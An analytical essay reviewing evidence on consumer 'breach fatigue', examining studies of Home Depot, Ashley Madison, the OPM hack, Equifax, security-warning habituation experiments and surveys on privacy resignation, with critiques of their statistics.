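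- γₜ covers whatever happened to all the stores in week *t*, such as a holiday or the end of summer.
- εᵢₜ is the remaining variation, which the other terms don't explain.

Some invented figures show how it works:

| | Weekly sales before | Weekly sales after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe's within three miles | $100,000 | $84,000 | 84% |
| No Lowe's within three miles | $80,000 | $72,000 | 90% |

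Both groups of stores lose sales in autumn, but those near a Lowe's lose more. Dividing 0.84 by 0.90 gives 0.933, so having a Lowe's nearby reduced a store's sales by 6.7 percent after the breach, and β₁ is about −0.07.

The calculation assumes that sales in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the breach. To check this, Hydari and colleagues estimated the gap between the groups for each week, relative to its size in the week before the news. They found no change in the earlier weeks, which supports the assumption, and none in the later weeks either.

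### What the estimates rule out

For the whole period after the news, the estimate of β₁ was 0.00 for sales and 0.01 for the number of customer visits. The standard error for sales was 0.09, so the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.00 − 1.96 × 0.09 = −0.176. This is a change in the logarithm of sales, equivalent to a fall of 16 percent (*e* to the power of −0.176 is 0.84).

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | As a percentage |
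|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log sales | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.18 to +0.18 | −16% to +19% |
| Log visits | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.05 to +0.07 | −5% to +7% |

The estimate of zero change in sales is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the data can't exclude a 16 percent loss over eleven weeks. Home Depot's US stores took in about $80 billion that fiscal year, or $40 million each, so a loss of that size would have cost the average store about $1.4 million in sales. Hydari and colleagues correctly report that they found no evidence of a decline, but in places they argue as though they had shown there was none.

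Visits are better evidence than sales of whether customers left. Sales vary a lot from week to week, perhaps because a few people buy a whole kitchen, while visits are steadier. The visits result rules out a fall of more than about 5 percent at stores near a Lowe's, relative to other stores. This limit is approximate because the published figures have only two decimal places. If visits fell by 5 percent, a 16 percent fall in sales would require customers to spend about 12 percent less per visit. That could happen if people still bought paint at Home Depot but went to Lowe's for a new bathroom. But it would be an odd response to the theft of card numbers, since a thief gets the same number from either purchase.

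Changing the three-mile limit made little difference. With limits between one and six miles, the estimates for sales ranged from −0.04 to 0.04, with standard errors of 0.08 to 0.13. The researchers also found no effect when they divided the stores into four groups by earlier sales, but these comparisons are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. In one group, the interval runs from a fall of 36 percent to a rise of 57 percent.

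All these versions use all 302 stores and change only the cutoff between the groups. A sharper test would drop the stores in the middle and compare the 114 that had a Lowe's within one mile with the 52 that had none within six miles. Customers with a Lowe's that close could switch with almost no effort, and far fewer would bother if the nearest one was over six miles away.

### Losses that both groups shared

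The study can't detect a loss that was the same at both groups of stores. The week terms, γₜ, remove everything that affected all the stores equally in a given week, including any general drop in sales that the breach caused.

In the invented example, suppose autumn alone would have reduced sales by 6 percent everywhere and the breach caused the rest of the decline. The breach then reduced sales by 10.6 percent at stores near a Lowe's and by 4.3 percent at the others, but the method still gives 6.7 percent. If the breach had reduced sales by 10 percent at every store, the method would give zero.

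Home Depot could easily have lost some business at all its stores. People might have postponed a project or bought their screws at a local hardware shop. Some customers would also drive to a Lowe's four miles away, even though their Home Depot counts as having no competitor. Such losses at the 114 stores would hide similar losses at the 188.

Using debit-card data could create the opposite problem, because a loyal customer who started paying by credit card would disappear from the bank's records. In the Ponemon survey that Dark Reading reported that autumn, about half of respondents said they were using their debit cards less. But if customers in both groups changed cards equally often, the week terms would remove this effect too, and the estimate of switching to Lowe's would still be right. Shoppers may also have changed cards less than they said. Rippleshot's *The Two Long Term Consequences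 of Data Breaches* describes research in which people rated the security of debit cards 11.3 percent lower, relative to other ways of paying, soon after the Target breach, but the cards they used did not change significantly.

The study therefore tests whether customers kept shopping at Home Depot because they had no alternative. If that were the main reason, visits should have fallen more at stores near a Lowe's. Any such difference was probably smaller than 5 percent, so a lack of competitors can't explain much of the weak reaction at Home Depot.

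Customers may have seen little point in switching. Hydari and colleagues note that learning of one breach barely changes a shopper's estimate of the chance of another. Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016), in *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, add that a person who switches has to give the same data to a second company, often without being able to tell whether it is more careful. Staying also cost customers little. US law makes banks and card companies bear most of the loss from disputed charges, and Matt Schulz, an analyst at CreditCards.com, told Lemos that the public might be realizing how small its own liability was. Customers who reasoned this way were not necessarily tired of breaches, and might have reacted the same way to the first one.

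### What breach victims did

Other researchers have followed individual customers instead of stores. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 earlier studies of how people react to breaches. Only three tracked the behavior of people whose own data had been in a real breach, and all three found a fairly small or short reaction.

*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) examines a US department store chain that lost the card details of people who had shopped in its physical stores during a certain period. It compares these customers with others whose details were safe. The affected customers spent significantly less and moved some of their purchases to the retailer's other channels. The most regular customers reacted least. According to Hydari and colleagues, the fall in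 spending faded over time.

Customers who move to another channel of the same retailer are taking a precaution, which costs the company much less than losing them. Home Depot's customers had little opportunity to do this, because 95.5 percent of its revenue came from its stores. The comparison with unaffected customers has a limitation similar to the one in the Home Depot study. Unaffected customers could also read about the breach, and if it discouraged them from shopping there, the estimate would miss that part of the loss.

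People took a similar precaution in India after a breach at a food delivery platform exposed the names, email addresses and passwords of 17 million users. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (2024) found that digital payments fell by 9 percent relative to cash, although the company said that no payment details had leaked. This drop had disappeared three months later. Few customers left the platform, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

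People soon stopped worrying about stolen card numbers and passwords, perhaps because these are easy to replace. The breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, was different because exposure could ruin a marriage. On the day of the announcement, users learned that hackers had their real names and addresses. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg studied what users did next, using the accounts of 43,000 paying male users in the United States, according to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019).

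The breach affected every user, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Turjeman and Feinberg compared each group of users with people who had joined earlier, at the same number of weeks after joining. Someone in his tenth week when the news broke was matched with men whose tenth week had passed quietly. The table gives the change in the share of users who did each thing, in percentage points:

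| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched for other users | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

Roughly 25 to 35 percent of users searched in a given week around the breach, so searching fell by a tenth or a little more. Michigan News called the average fall "surprisingly modest" given the nature of the site and the heavy media coverage. Married men reacted more strongly than single men, which makes sense because they had more to lose.

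Turjeman and Feinberg saw hints by the third week that activity was returning to normal, but the evidence is weak. Photo deletions stopped rising, but men who had already deleted their photos couldn't delete them again. Searching had not recovered, and messaging had recovered by only half a point. A standard difference-in-differences calculation on the same data shows falls two to three and a half times as large in the second and third weeks, with no recovery in messaging, though the researchers consider that calculation the least reliable of those they tried.

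Even if users had seemed completely indifferent in the third week, their behavior would be hard to interpret. The hackers already had the names, and users could not get them back by closing their accounts. A user who expected to be found out whatever he did had little reason to leave, even if he was terrified.

In *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, Molitor studied a larger breach in the hotel industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. The Home Depot data cover eleven weeks after the news, long enough to include a dip of that length, but they would not show one that affected all the stores equally.

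### What people say they will do

Surveys usually suggest that breaches drive away far more customers than these studies found. In October 2014, weeks after news of the Home Depot breach, CreditCards.com published the telephone poll of 865 Americans that Lemos reported. Forty-five percent said they would definitely or probably not shop at a breached retailer that holiday season. The share was 56 percent in households earning less than $30,000 a year and 31 percent in those earning $75,000 or more.

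A month later, Ponemon's figure was only 14 percent. The two surveys asked different questions, and American shoppers' attitudes had surely not changed that much in a few weeks. CreditCards.com asked people to imagine one breached shop, while Ponemon counted people who cared enough about privacy for a breach to affect their behavior.

The same thing happened in November 2018, when two companies with similar survey results each described them in the way that suited its business. Ping Identity (2018), which sells login security, announced that consumers were abandoning brands after breaches. In its survey, 36 percent said they would stop dealing with a brand altogether. A week later, *Among Other Key Findings “Breach Fatigue Epidemic” Is Numbing Shoppers Security Fears* (2018), from the customer-service software company UJET, drew the opposite conclusion. According to MediaPost's *Breach Fatigue*,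 77 percent of the 1,505 consumers UJET surveyed worried about security, but only 29 percent said that a recent major breach would stop them shopping at a store. The 36 and 29 percent figures are quite close, considering that Ping Identity also surveyed people in Britain, France and Germany.

Ablon and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, surveyed 2,038 American adults in May and June 2015 about what they had done after being notified of a breach. Of these, 998 remembered receiving a notice. After their most recent notice, 11 percent had stopped dealing with the company, 23 percent had given it less business, 65 percent had changed nothing and 1 percent had given it more business.

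| Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lemos, October 2014 | Would definitely or probably avoid a breached retailer over the holidays | 45% |
| Dark Reading, November 2014 | A breach would affect where they shop or bank | 14% |
| Ping Identity, November 2018 | Would stop dealing with the brand altogether | 36% |
| MediaPost, on the survey of November 2018 | Would stop shopping at the store | 29% |
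| Ablon and colleagues, May to June 2015 | Had stopped dealing with the company | 11% |

Even 11 percent may be too high for a shop like Home Depot. If that share of visits had moved from Home Depot to a nearby Lowe's, the data on visits would almost certainly have shown it. People may misremember why they stopped using a company, or overstate their resolve. But not every Home Depot customer had a card stolen, so visits by victims could have fallen further than the average.

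The RAND survey covered all kinds of organizations, including some that were hard to leave. Among people who had lost health information, 27 percent had left the organization or cut back their dealings with it, compared with 37 percent of those who had lost card details. One respondent wrote, "I cannot change my health insurance." A lack of alternatives probably mattered in the health cases, though it seems to have mattered little at Home Depot.

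Many of those who stayed took other precautions. Of the people who had been offered free credit monitoring or similar help, 62 percent said they had accepted it, compared with 29 percent in a 2014 Ponemon report. About half had changed a password or PIN, and 22 percent had done nothing. People who had given up probably wouldn't have taken these steps. It seems more likely that they chose easy precautions over more demanding ones. Seventy-seven percent were also satisfied with how the company had responded.

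UJET's survey doesn't show why many of the 77 percent who worried would keep shopping at a breached store. They may be resigned to breaches, lack alternatives, or have learned that the harm is small.

### Why one breach can't show a trend

The Home Depot study provides some evidence that customers reacted weakly but, like a single survey, can't show whether reactions weakened over time. Comparing winter 2013 sales at Target stores with and without a Walmart nearby would give an earlier result to set beside it. If Target had lost visits and Home Depot had not, fatigue would be one possible reason, although the two chains have different customers.

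Ablon and colleagues wrote that customers either didn't mind breaches or were becoming desensitized to them. Comparing the surveys over time doesn't settle which, because the trend depends on the starting survey. Willingness to leave seems to have doubled between Ponemon's 14 percent in 2014 and UJET's 29 percent in 2018, but to have fallen by a third if the starting point is CreditCards.com's 45 percent. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Consumers Vote with their Wallets* (2014) said that the events of 2013 had shattered consumers' indifference, which would mean that they were becoming more sensitive to breaches.

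The studies of victims show that reactions fade over the weeks or months after a single breach. A customer can recover from one breach in three months and be just as upset by the next. This kind of fading would make a company's punishment short, but the punishment wouldn't get shorter with each new breach.

Schlackl and colleagues came closer to testing fatigue. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would tell users whether Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained their data through a personality quiz. The researchers surveyed 380 American users just before the notices went out and again about two weeks later, by which time 104 had learned they were victims. Compared with the others, the victims' trust in Facebook fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, and their intention to keep using it fell by 0.24 points. Among the 183 people who answered again six months later,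 these differences had disappeared.

About half of the users had already been through another breach. When they learned that Facebook had exposed their data, their attitudes worsened at least as much as those of first-time victims, but only the first-time victims became less willing to stay. Habituation should have dulled the repeat victims' feelings too, so their response looks more like resignation, or a realistic view that leaving Facebook means losing touch with friends. In a later experiment with 653 people and an invented social network, Schlackl and colleagues found that victims who felt unable to leave came to think better of the network, apparently to ease the discomfort of staying. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* therefore warns companies not to mistake continued use for restored confidence.

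The result on willingness to stay is fragile. It comes from splitting 104 victims into two groups, which may have differed in ways other than their experience of breaches. The overall fall in willingness to stay also disappeared when the researchers left out the 27 victims who had logged into the quiz app themselves. A better test would expose the same people to several breaches and measure their reaction each time.

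## The 2015 federal personnel breach and experiments on repeated exposure

On June 4, 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds the federal government's staff records, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. They had copied 4.2 million personnel files, 5.6 million fingerprint records and 21.5 million files from background investigations. Applicants for a security clearance must list their past homes, foreign trips and relatives, so the files also covered many people who had never worked for the government. FBI director James Comey's own form named his whole family, including his siblings and five children.

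In *Modeling Public Response to Data Breaches*, Bachura, Valecha and colleagues (2017) used Twitter to study how the public reacted to the breach. The team included Rui Chen, whose work on breach fatigue the insurance press covered in 2018. The researchers bought 18,764 tweets with the hashtag #OPMHack, posted by 8,379 users between June 4 and July 31. They then used a program to score each tweet by the share of its words that appear on lists of anxious, angry and sad words.

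The researchers expected the public to go through a version of the five stages of grief. They replaced denial with anxiety, because nobody could deny such a widely reported breach, and dropped bargaining, because victims had nothing to bargain with. That left anxiety, anger, sadness and acceptance. The tweets seemed to fit this sequence, with high anxiety early on, then a long period of anger, then a sharp rise in sadness before people stopped tweeting much about the breach.

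The order of the news could have produced the same sequence. The team's earlier paper, *An exploration of public reaction to the OPM data breach notifications*, found that people expressed anxiety when they feared the breach affected them, anger about missing safeguards, and sadness about how severe it was. In early June, people were finding out whose data the hackers had. Later that month, the agency's chief information officer was playing down early warning signs, and on July 9 the agency revealed the full scale of the theft. Habituation requires an unchanged stimulus, but the news about the breach changed every week or two.

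The researchers also compared 140 users who said they were victims with everyone else. The victims' tweets were sadder (*p* = 0.042) but no more anxious or angry. With three emotions tested, the chance that at least one would differ this much by luck is about one in eight. The team found many of the victims by searching for phrases such as "they lost my data". If the program counts "lost" as a sad word, those tweets would score as sadder regardless of how the victims felt.

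### The fall from 35 to 84 percent

The claim about fatigue rests on how quickly people stopped tweeting after each piece of news. Bachura and colleagues identified six important events:

| Date in 2015 | News |
|---|---|
| Monday, June 8 | Investigators find that the stolen files contain many kinds of personal data |
| Friday, June 12 | The agency announces a second breach, which may include security clearance data |
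| Tuesday, June 16 | The director confirms the loss of security clearance data |
| Wednesday, June 24 | The chief information officer plays down the early warning signs |
| Thursday, July 9 | The agency reveals that the breach affects 21.5 million background files |
| Friday, July 10 | The director resigns |

After the first four events, the number of tweets fell by an average of 35 percent the next day. After the last two, which the researchers treated together, it fell by 84 percent. In Iowa State University's *Combating data breach fatigue*, Chen said the faster drop indicated either acceptance or the apathy expected as breach fatigue set in. The university placed the 84 percent fall near the end of the two months, but it came after five weeks, with three weeks of tweets left.

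One simpler explanation is that July 11 was a Saturday, and the researchers note that people tweeted less about the breach at weekends. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since June 12 was a Friday and so was also followed by a weekend. Another is that the director's resignation gave the story a natural ending, which left less to discuss.

The percentage drop also depends on the height of the spike. The hashtag averaged about 320 tweets a day. If people normally post 300 and news raises this to 460 for one day, the return to 300 is a fall of 35 percent. If bigger news raises it to 1,900, the same return is a fall of 84 percent. A steeper drop can therefore follow a stronger reaction, which is the opposite of fatigue. By July 9, people had been reading about this breach for five weeks, yet they still responded to the new revelations.

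Interest in almost any news story fades, and the tweets cover only one breach, so they can't show whether people reacted less to the next one. Bachura and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't yet test for fatigue directly, and proposed checking whether victims turned down offers such as free credit monitoring. A high refusal rate would not prove fatigue without an earlier rate to compare it with.

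### Press coverage and searches across breaches

Some early figures suggest that journalists lost interest in breaches. According to IAPP's *Breach media reports down* (2010), the Open Security Foundation estimated that the world's media had gone from reporting about 1,000 breaches a month between 2005 and 2008 to about 500, and speculated that the press was bored. The foundation was probably counting news reports rather than separate breaches, since FICO's later count works out at only about 50 breaches a month. The figures also don't show whether each breach received less coverage or there were fewer large breaches to cover.

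Sean Aday of George Washington University studied major news outlets from 2014 to 2017 and found that stories about cybersecurity became more common, according to the Hewlett Foundation, which commissioned the research. Many were about the latest breach rather than policy. The specialist news site studied in *An Exploratory Case Study on Data Breach Journalism* (2024) also published at a steady pace, but a site devoted to breaches would be among the last to reduce its coverage of them.

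Google searches don't show a steady decline either. The security company Redscan examined 15 years of searches and found that the Equifax breach of 2017 attracted more interest than any other, according to ITPro's *Equifax named the most Googled data breach of all time*. By then, Americans had been reading about breaches for well over a decade. Yahoo's breaches affected several times as many accounts, so the number of victims doesn't explain the record. Redscan thought that Equifax's late and poorly explained disclosure might have increased interest.

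A fair test would compare stories or searches about breaches of similar size and type over many years. Such comparisons are hard to find. Buse and Meissner noted in *Much Ado About Hacking* that there was very little systematic knowledge even of how the news media debate cyber threats.

In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) examined the browsing histories of 303 people who had agreed to have monitoring software on their home computers. Only 48 of them, or 16 percent, had opened a page about any of six major incidents.

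| Incident | What was exposed or attacked | People who read about it |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Social Security numbers and financial data | 26 |
| WannaCry | Home and office computers, locked for ransom | 14 |
| Panama Papers | A law firm's files on offshore companies | 10 |
| Yahoo | Passwords and account details | 6 |
| Ashley Madison | Identities of people seeking affairs | 6 |
| Uber | Names and contact details | 4 |

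The counts aren't strictly comparable, because people joined and left the study at different times. But they aren't evidence that readers were losing interest, since Equifax was among the last of the six breaches to become public. The kind of data exposed seems to have mattered more. Of the 59 people probably affected by the Equifax breach, 15 read about it, compared with 1 of the 48 probably affected by the Yahoo breaches. After learning about Equifax, readers took an average of 5.35 further steps, such as reading advice or trying to freeze their credit reports, compared with 0.5 after learning about the Yahoo breaches.

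Bhagavatula and colleagues also tested whether people took less action if they had already read about other incidents in the set. They found no significant relationship (*p* = 0.237), and the estimate was slightly in the direction of more action. This is weak evidence against fatigue, because only 13 people read about more than one incident.

The low readership is a problem for habituation as an explanation, because people who have paid no attention to earlier breaches have had little chance to get used to them. Some may have seen headlines without clicking, heard the news on television or read it on their phones, which the monitoring software didn't cover. But in a follow-up survey of 109 participants in the same monitoring project, only 8 percent said they had read about the Yahoo breach online.

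### Getting used to security warnings

Laboratory researchers can control how often people see something. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that controlled how often people saw the warnings computers display before a user does something risky. The researchers scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day on five consecutive days, while a camera tracked their eyes.

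Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling. The researchers also included 20 new pictures every day to distinguish habituation from tiredness. A habituated person would respond less only to the repeated pictures, while a tired person would respond less to the new ones too.

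Both the brain scans and the eye tracking showed habituation. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. The number of stops fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 over a day's four viewings, and recovered by 0.37 overnight. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline within a day by about a third but did not increase the overnight recovery.

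The scans couldn't show whether people who paid less attention would also behave less safely. So the researchers set up an online store for phone apps and asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone or sell their browsing data. To make the danger seem real, they also told the students that someone else ran the store.

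The 102 students who stayed in the study saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, about a third of which listed something dangerous. At the start, they rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55 percent among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76 percent among those whose warnings kept changing.

Each warning had a small effect, but the effects accumulated. For warnings that never changed, the researchers' statistical model is approximately:

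log(odds of rejecting a dangerous app) = 2.082 − 0.027 × number of warnings already seen

The odds are the probability of rejecting the app divided by the probability of installing it. With no earlier warnings, the log odds of 2.082 correspond to an 89 percent chance of rejection. After 71 warnings, about the average for the whole study, the log odds fall to 2.082 − 0.027 × 71 = 0.165, or a 54 percent chance. A break of at least a day raised the log odds by 0.787, about as much as 29 fewer warnings, though this estimate is quite uncertain.

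Habituation may not explain the whole decline. No student who installed a dangerous app suffered any harm, so students could have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that the students who saw changing warnings had the same experience but remained more careful. This is a good argument that habituation caused the difference between the groups, which was 21 percentage points by the end. It doesn't explain why rejections also fell by 11 points among students whose warnings kept changing. Those students could have been learning from false alarms, or getting used to warnings in general.

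At the end of the experiment, the students still considered the risky permissions dangerous, rating their concern about them at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. This is close to the pattern expected from habituation, rather than from learning that harm is small, although the researchers didn't ask for the same ratings at the start.

### Getting used to news of wrongdoing

*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) studied moral judgments of companies rather than whether people ignore pop-ups. For 15 days, the researchers sent American volunteers five text messages a day, each with a headline about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some headlines appeared several times. On day 16, 607 people rated 16 false headlines, eight they had already seen and eight new ones,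 on scales from 0 to 100.

| | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
|---|---|---|
| How unethical is it? | 80.85 | 79.40 |
| How true is it? | 47.33 | 51.12 |

People rated the repeated wrongdoing as slightly less unethical. The standardized effect (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people) was 0.12. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 55 percent of people would rate the repeated headlines as less unethical and 45 percent would rate them as more unethical. The effect was about twice as large in comparable laboratory experiments in *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022), where people reread the descriptions within minutes.

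The difference may arise partly because people felt less angry about wrongdoing they had already read about. Their lower anger ratings accounted statistically for about two-thirds of it. Repetition also made the wrongdoing seem a little more common, which contributed less. People found the repeated headlines more believable than the new ones, so disbelief can't explain the difference.

The unethicality rating fell by about 0.80 points times the natural logarithm of the number of viewings, so each further repetition had a smaller effect. Seeing a headline twice instead of once lowered the rating by 0.80 × ln 2 = 0.55 points, and seeing it 16 times lowered the rating by 2.2 points. If the same curve continued, a person would have to read a headline about 270,000 times for the rating to fall by 10 points.

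The experiment repeated the same report, as happens when a story goes viral. A customer who reads about breaches at Target, Home Depot and Equifax is reading about three different acts, so the ratings of new headlines are more relevant to breach fatigue. After as many as 75 messages about corporate wrongdoing, people still rated unfamiliar wrongdoing an average of 81 out of 100. Pillai and colleagues had no group that received no messages, so their volunteers might have given even higher ratings two weeks earlier. But even if the messages had numbed them in general, they still disapproved strongly of new wrongdoing.

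### When habituation should weaken reactions to breaches

Habituation is specific to a stimulus, but it can spread to similar ones, which Vance and colleagues call *generalization*. This may partly explain why students in their app store, where most warnings were harmless, also became careless about the dangerous ones. Breach notification letters could have the same effect. They tend to look alike, and laws with low reporting thresholds produce many letters about minor incidents. Someone who has thrown away several letters about a leaked email address may throw away the one about a stolen Social Security number.

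News of a breach varies much more than a form letter, because the company, the data and the victims change. This variation should slow habituation, as it did when the warnings changed color or moved. A striking enough event can also restore the response to the old stimulus, an effect psychologists call *dishabituation*. A frightening breach might therefore make people read their next routine letter more carefully, but neither experiment tested this.

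Time between exposures also weakens habituation. The students saw nearly five warnings a day, and even one night's rest restored some of the attention measured in the scanner. Breach letters usually arrive weeks or months apart, which should allow much more recovery. People who follow security news every day are more likely to get used to it, and they include many of the journalists and professionals who write about breach fatigue.

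Psychologists have also long held that people habituate less to intense stimuli than to weak ones, and may not habituate at all to very intense ones. Neither experiment tested this, since nobody lost money or photos and the wrongdoing in the headlines happened to someone else. If the principle applies to breaches, people should get used to hearing about other people's stolen passwords long before they get used to having money stolen from their own bank accounts.

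## Equifax, 2017: resignation when nobody can leave

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which collect records of people's loans and payments and sell reports on them to lenders, landlords and employers. In the spring of 2017, hackers got in through a known flaw in its web software that the company had failed to patch. Equifax announced the theft on September 7 and eventually put the number of victims at about 147 million, nearly half the US population. *I've Got Nothing to Lose* (Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues, 2018) reports that the hackers took names, birth dates, addresses, Social Security numbers, driver's license numbers and about 209,000 credit card numbers.

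Shoppers who lost faith in Home Depot could switch to Lowe's, but Equifax's victims could not leave. Equifax's main customers are the businesses that buy credit reports. Most victims had never chosen to deal with the company, and they could not stop it from collecting their data from banks and card issuers. They stayed in its files whether they were furious, resigned or indifferent, so we can't infer how they felt from the fact that they stayed.

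One might therefore have expected the breach to cost Equifax very little. In *Reactions to data breaches that pose (no) risk*, Schlackl and Pethig (2024) conclude from earlier research that when a breach hurts a company, the damage seems to come mainly from customers' reactions.

### What the breach cost Equifax, and what victims received

Equifax's share price fell 35 percent, from $142.72 on September 7 to $92.98 on September 15. Most recent studies of breaches find an average loss of about 1 percent or less. Investors probably feared lawsuits, fines and new regulation. The chief information officer and the chief security officer left that same week, and the chief executive, Richard Smith, followed on September 26. Revenue still grew by about 1 percent in 2018, and by the summer of 2019 the share price had roughly recovered.

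In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle with federal regulators and the states, including up to $425 million for victims. Split equally among 147 million people, the $425 million would come to $2.89 each. Victims who already had credit monitoring could claim $125 in cash instead of a free subscription. But the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. Millions filed claims, and the Federal Trade Commission soon warned them to expect far less than $125. Many eventually received only a few dollars.

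Investors, regulators and the press all reacted strongly to the Equifax breach, even though breaches had been routine news for more than a decade. But most of the victims did little to protect themselves.

### Why victims didn't freeze their credit

The best protection was a credit freeze, which stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report, making it hard for a thief to borrow in that person's name. A victim had to place a freeze at each of the three bureaus. In many states each bureau charged $5 to $10, so freezing all three cost $15 to $30, and unfreezing them to apply for a loan cost as much again. A fraud alert was free but weaker, because it asks lenders to check an applicant's identity more carefully and some ignore it.

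Zou and colleagues cite figures from the credit-monitoring site Credit Sesame showing that only 0.44 percent of credit reports at TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, had a freeze ten days after Equifax announced the breach. A lack of alternatives to Equifax can't explain why so few people froze their credit, because anyone could do so without finding a substitute.

To find out why, Zou and colleagues interviewed 24 people in January and February 2018. They advertised a study of personal finance and credit bureaus, without mentioning Equifax, to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about the breach. Twenty participants knew that one of the big bureaus had been breached, and 19 named identity theft as a likely consequence. Yet 14 had taken no protective measures. Four had a credit freeze with at least one bureau, but only one had paid to freeze her credit at all three after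 the breach.

The most common belief, held by 17 participants, was that the breach had probably not affected them. Four of them had some reason to think so, because they had checked Equifax's website and been told their data was safe, although the site was known to give inconsistent results. But Equifax had lost data on more than half of American adults, so about 14 people in a typical group of 24 would have been victims. Five participants thought that thieves would go after someone richer. One woman with a bad credit record said, "Nobody can hurt me, it's already at the lowest place." Even a well-off woman with an excellent credit score expected thieves to prefer people like her son.

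Six people were reassured because nothing bad had happened to them yet. That reasoning makes much less sense for a stolen Social Security number, which a thief can still use years later, than for a stolen card number, which a bank soon cancels. *Prior Fraud Exposure and Precautionary Credit Market* (2022) notes that people who take precautions typically wait until after an incident.

Many participants also didn't know what they could do. Half thought a credit freeze meant freezing their credit cards, and only three could correctly describe a fraud alert. Cost put others off. Seven said freezes should be free, and five called paid identity-theft protection a waste of money.

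Hardly anyone gave resignation as the reason for ignoring the breach. One woman said "I feel powerless" and that she had given up, but she was talking about an earlier struggle to correct errors in her credit report. Another woman, who said she preferred not to think about identity theft "because you'll just be screwed," was the only person who paid to freeze her credit at all three bureaus. She did so after a technically minded colleague emailed her instructions. People who sound fatalistic may still act when someone they trust gives them something specific to do.

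Earlier breaches had helped some participants. All three who understood fraud alerts had learned about them when a company offered the service as compensation for a previous breach. One man had already frozen his credit at all three bureaus after an earlier breach. He had little left to do when the news about Equifax came out, so anyone counting new freezes would have wrongly classed him as apathetic.

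Another man turned down Equifax's free credit monitoring because he no longer trusted the company with his data. The researchers who studied tweets about the federal personnel breach had proposed using such refusals to detect fatigue, but a fatigued person would presumably not have cared enough to distrust anyone.

The study shows that several reasons lead to the same inaction, and that people often have more than one. It can't show how common each reason was nationwide, because it had only 24 participants and they were more educated than average.

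People may also not know about the breach itself. In an online survey, researchers showed 413 people up to three breaches that had exposed their data. They had not known about 74 percent of these breaches, which fits the low readership that Bhagavatula and colleagues found in browsing histories. Most expected no harm from the breaches. Some said they would now take action, but a follow-up survey of 108 of them found that many had not, partly because of apathy. People may be resigned to breaches in general, but their failure to respond to one they never heard about isn't evidence of resignation.

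### Measuring resignation

The main attempt to measure resignation is *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, in which Turow, Hennessy and Draper disputed marketers' frequent argument that people willingly trade their data for discounts and other benefits. They proposed that many people dislike the exchange but think it is pointless to resist. In early 2015 they commissioned a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. They classed respondents as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little.

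Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, repeated the questions with 2,014 people in August and September 2022:

| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Have come to accept or believe they have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Agree with both ("resigned") | 58% | 74% |

Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* presents this as a large rise in resignation. A 16-point difference is too big to be sampling error, but the surveys were not identical. In 2015 everyone answered by telephone, while in 2022 about 95 percent answered online. The wording in the published 2022 table is also different, with "come to believe" they had little control in place of the 2015 statement's "come to accept". Someone who refuses to accept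 having little control might still believe they have little, so the new wording could have raised the figure.

Neither statement measures whether people have stopped trying to protect themselves. The 2022 survey came closer with another statement, that it makes no difference whether people try to protect their personal data online, and only 46 percent agreed. Depending on the question, three-quarters or slightly less than half of Americans are resigned. Both surveys were also about marketers collecting data, which people may see differently from criminals stealing it.

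#### Does resignation affect what people do?

In both surveys, people were asked to imagine that their usual supermarket offered them discounts in exchange for information about their purchases. In 2015, 43 percent said they would accept, and 57 percent of those who accepted were resigned. Turow and colleagues took this as support for their explanation, because far fewer of the people who accepted believed in the tradeoff. But 58 percent of the whole sample was resigned, so resigned people were no more likely than anyone else to take the discount:

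- Resigned people who accepted: 0.43 × 0.57 / 0.58 = 42 percent
- Other people who accepted: 0.43 × 0.43 / 0.42 = 44 percent

Turow and colleagues report the same result as a correlation of −0.01 between resignation and taking the discount. Most of those who took the discount were resigned only because most respondents were, whether or not they took it.

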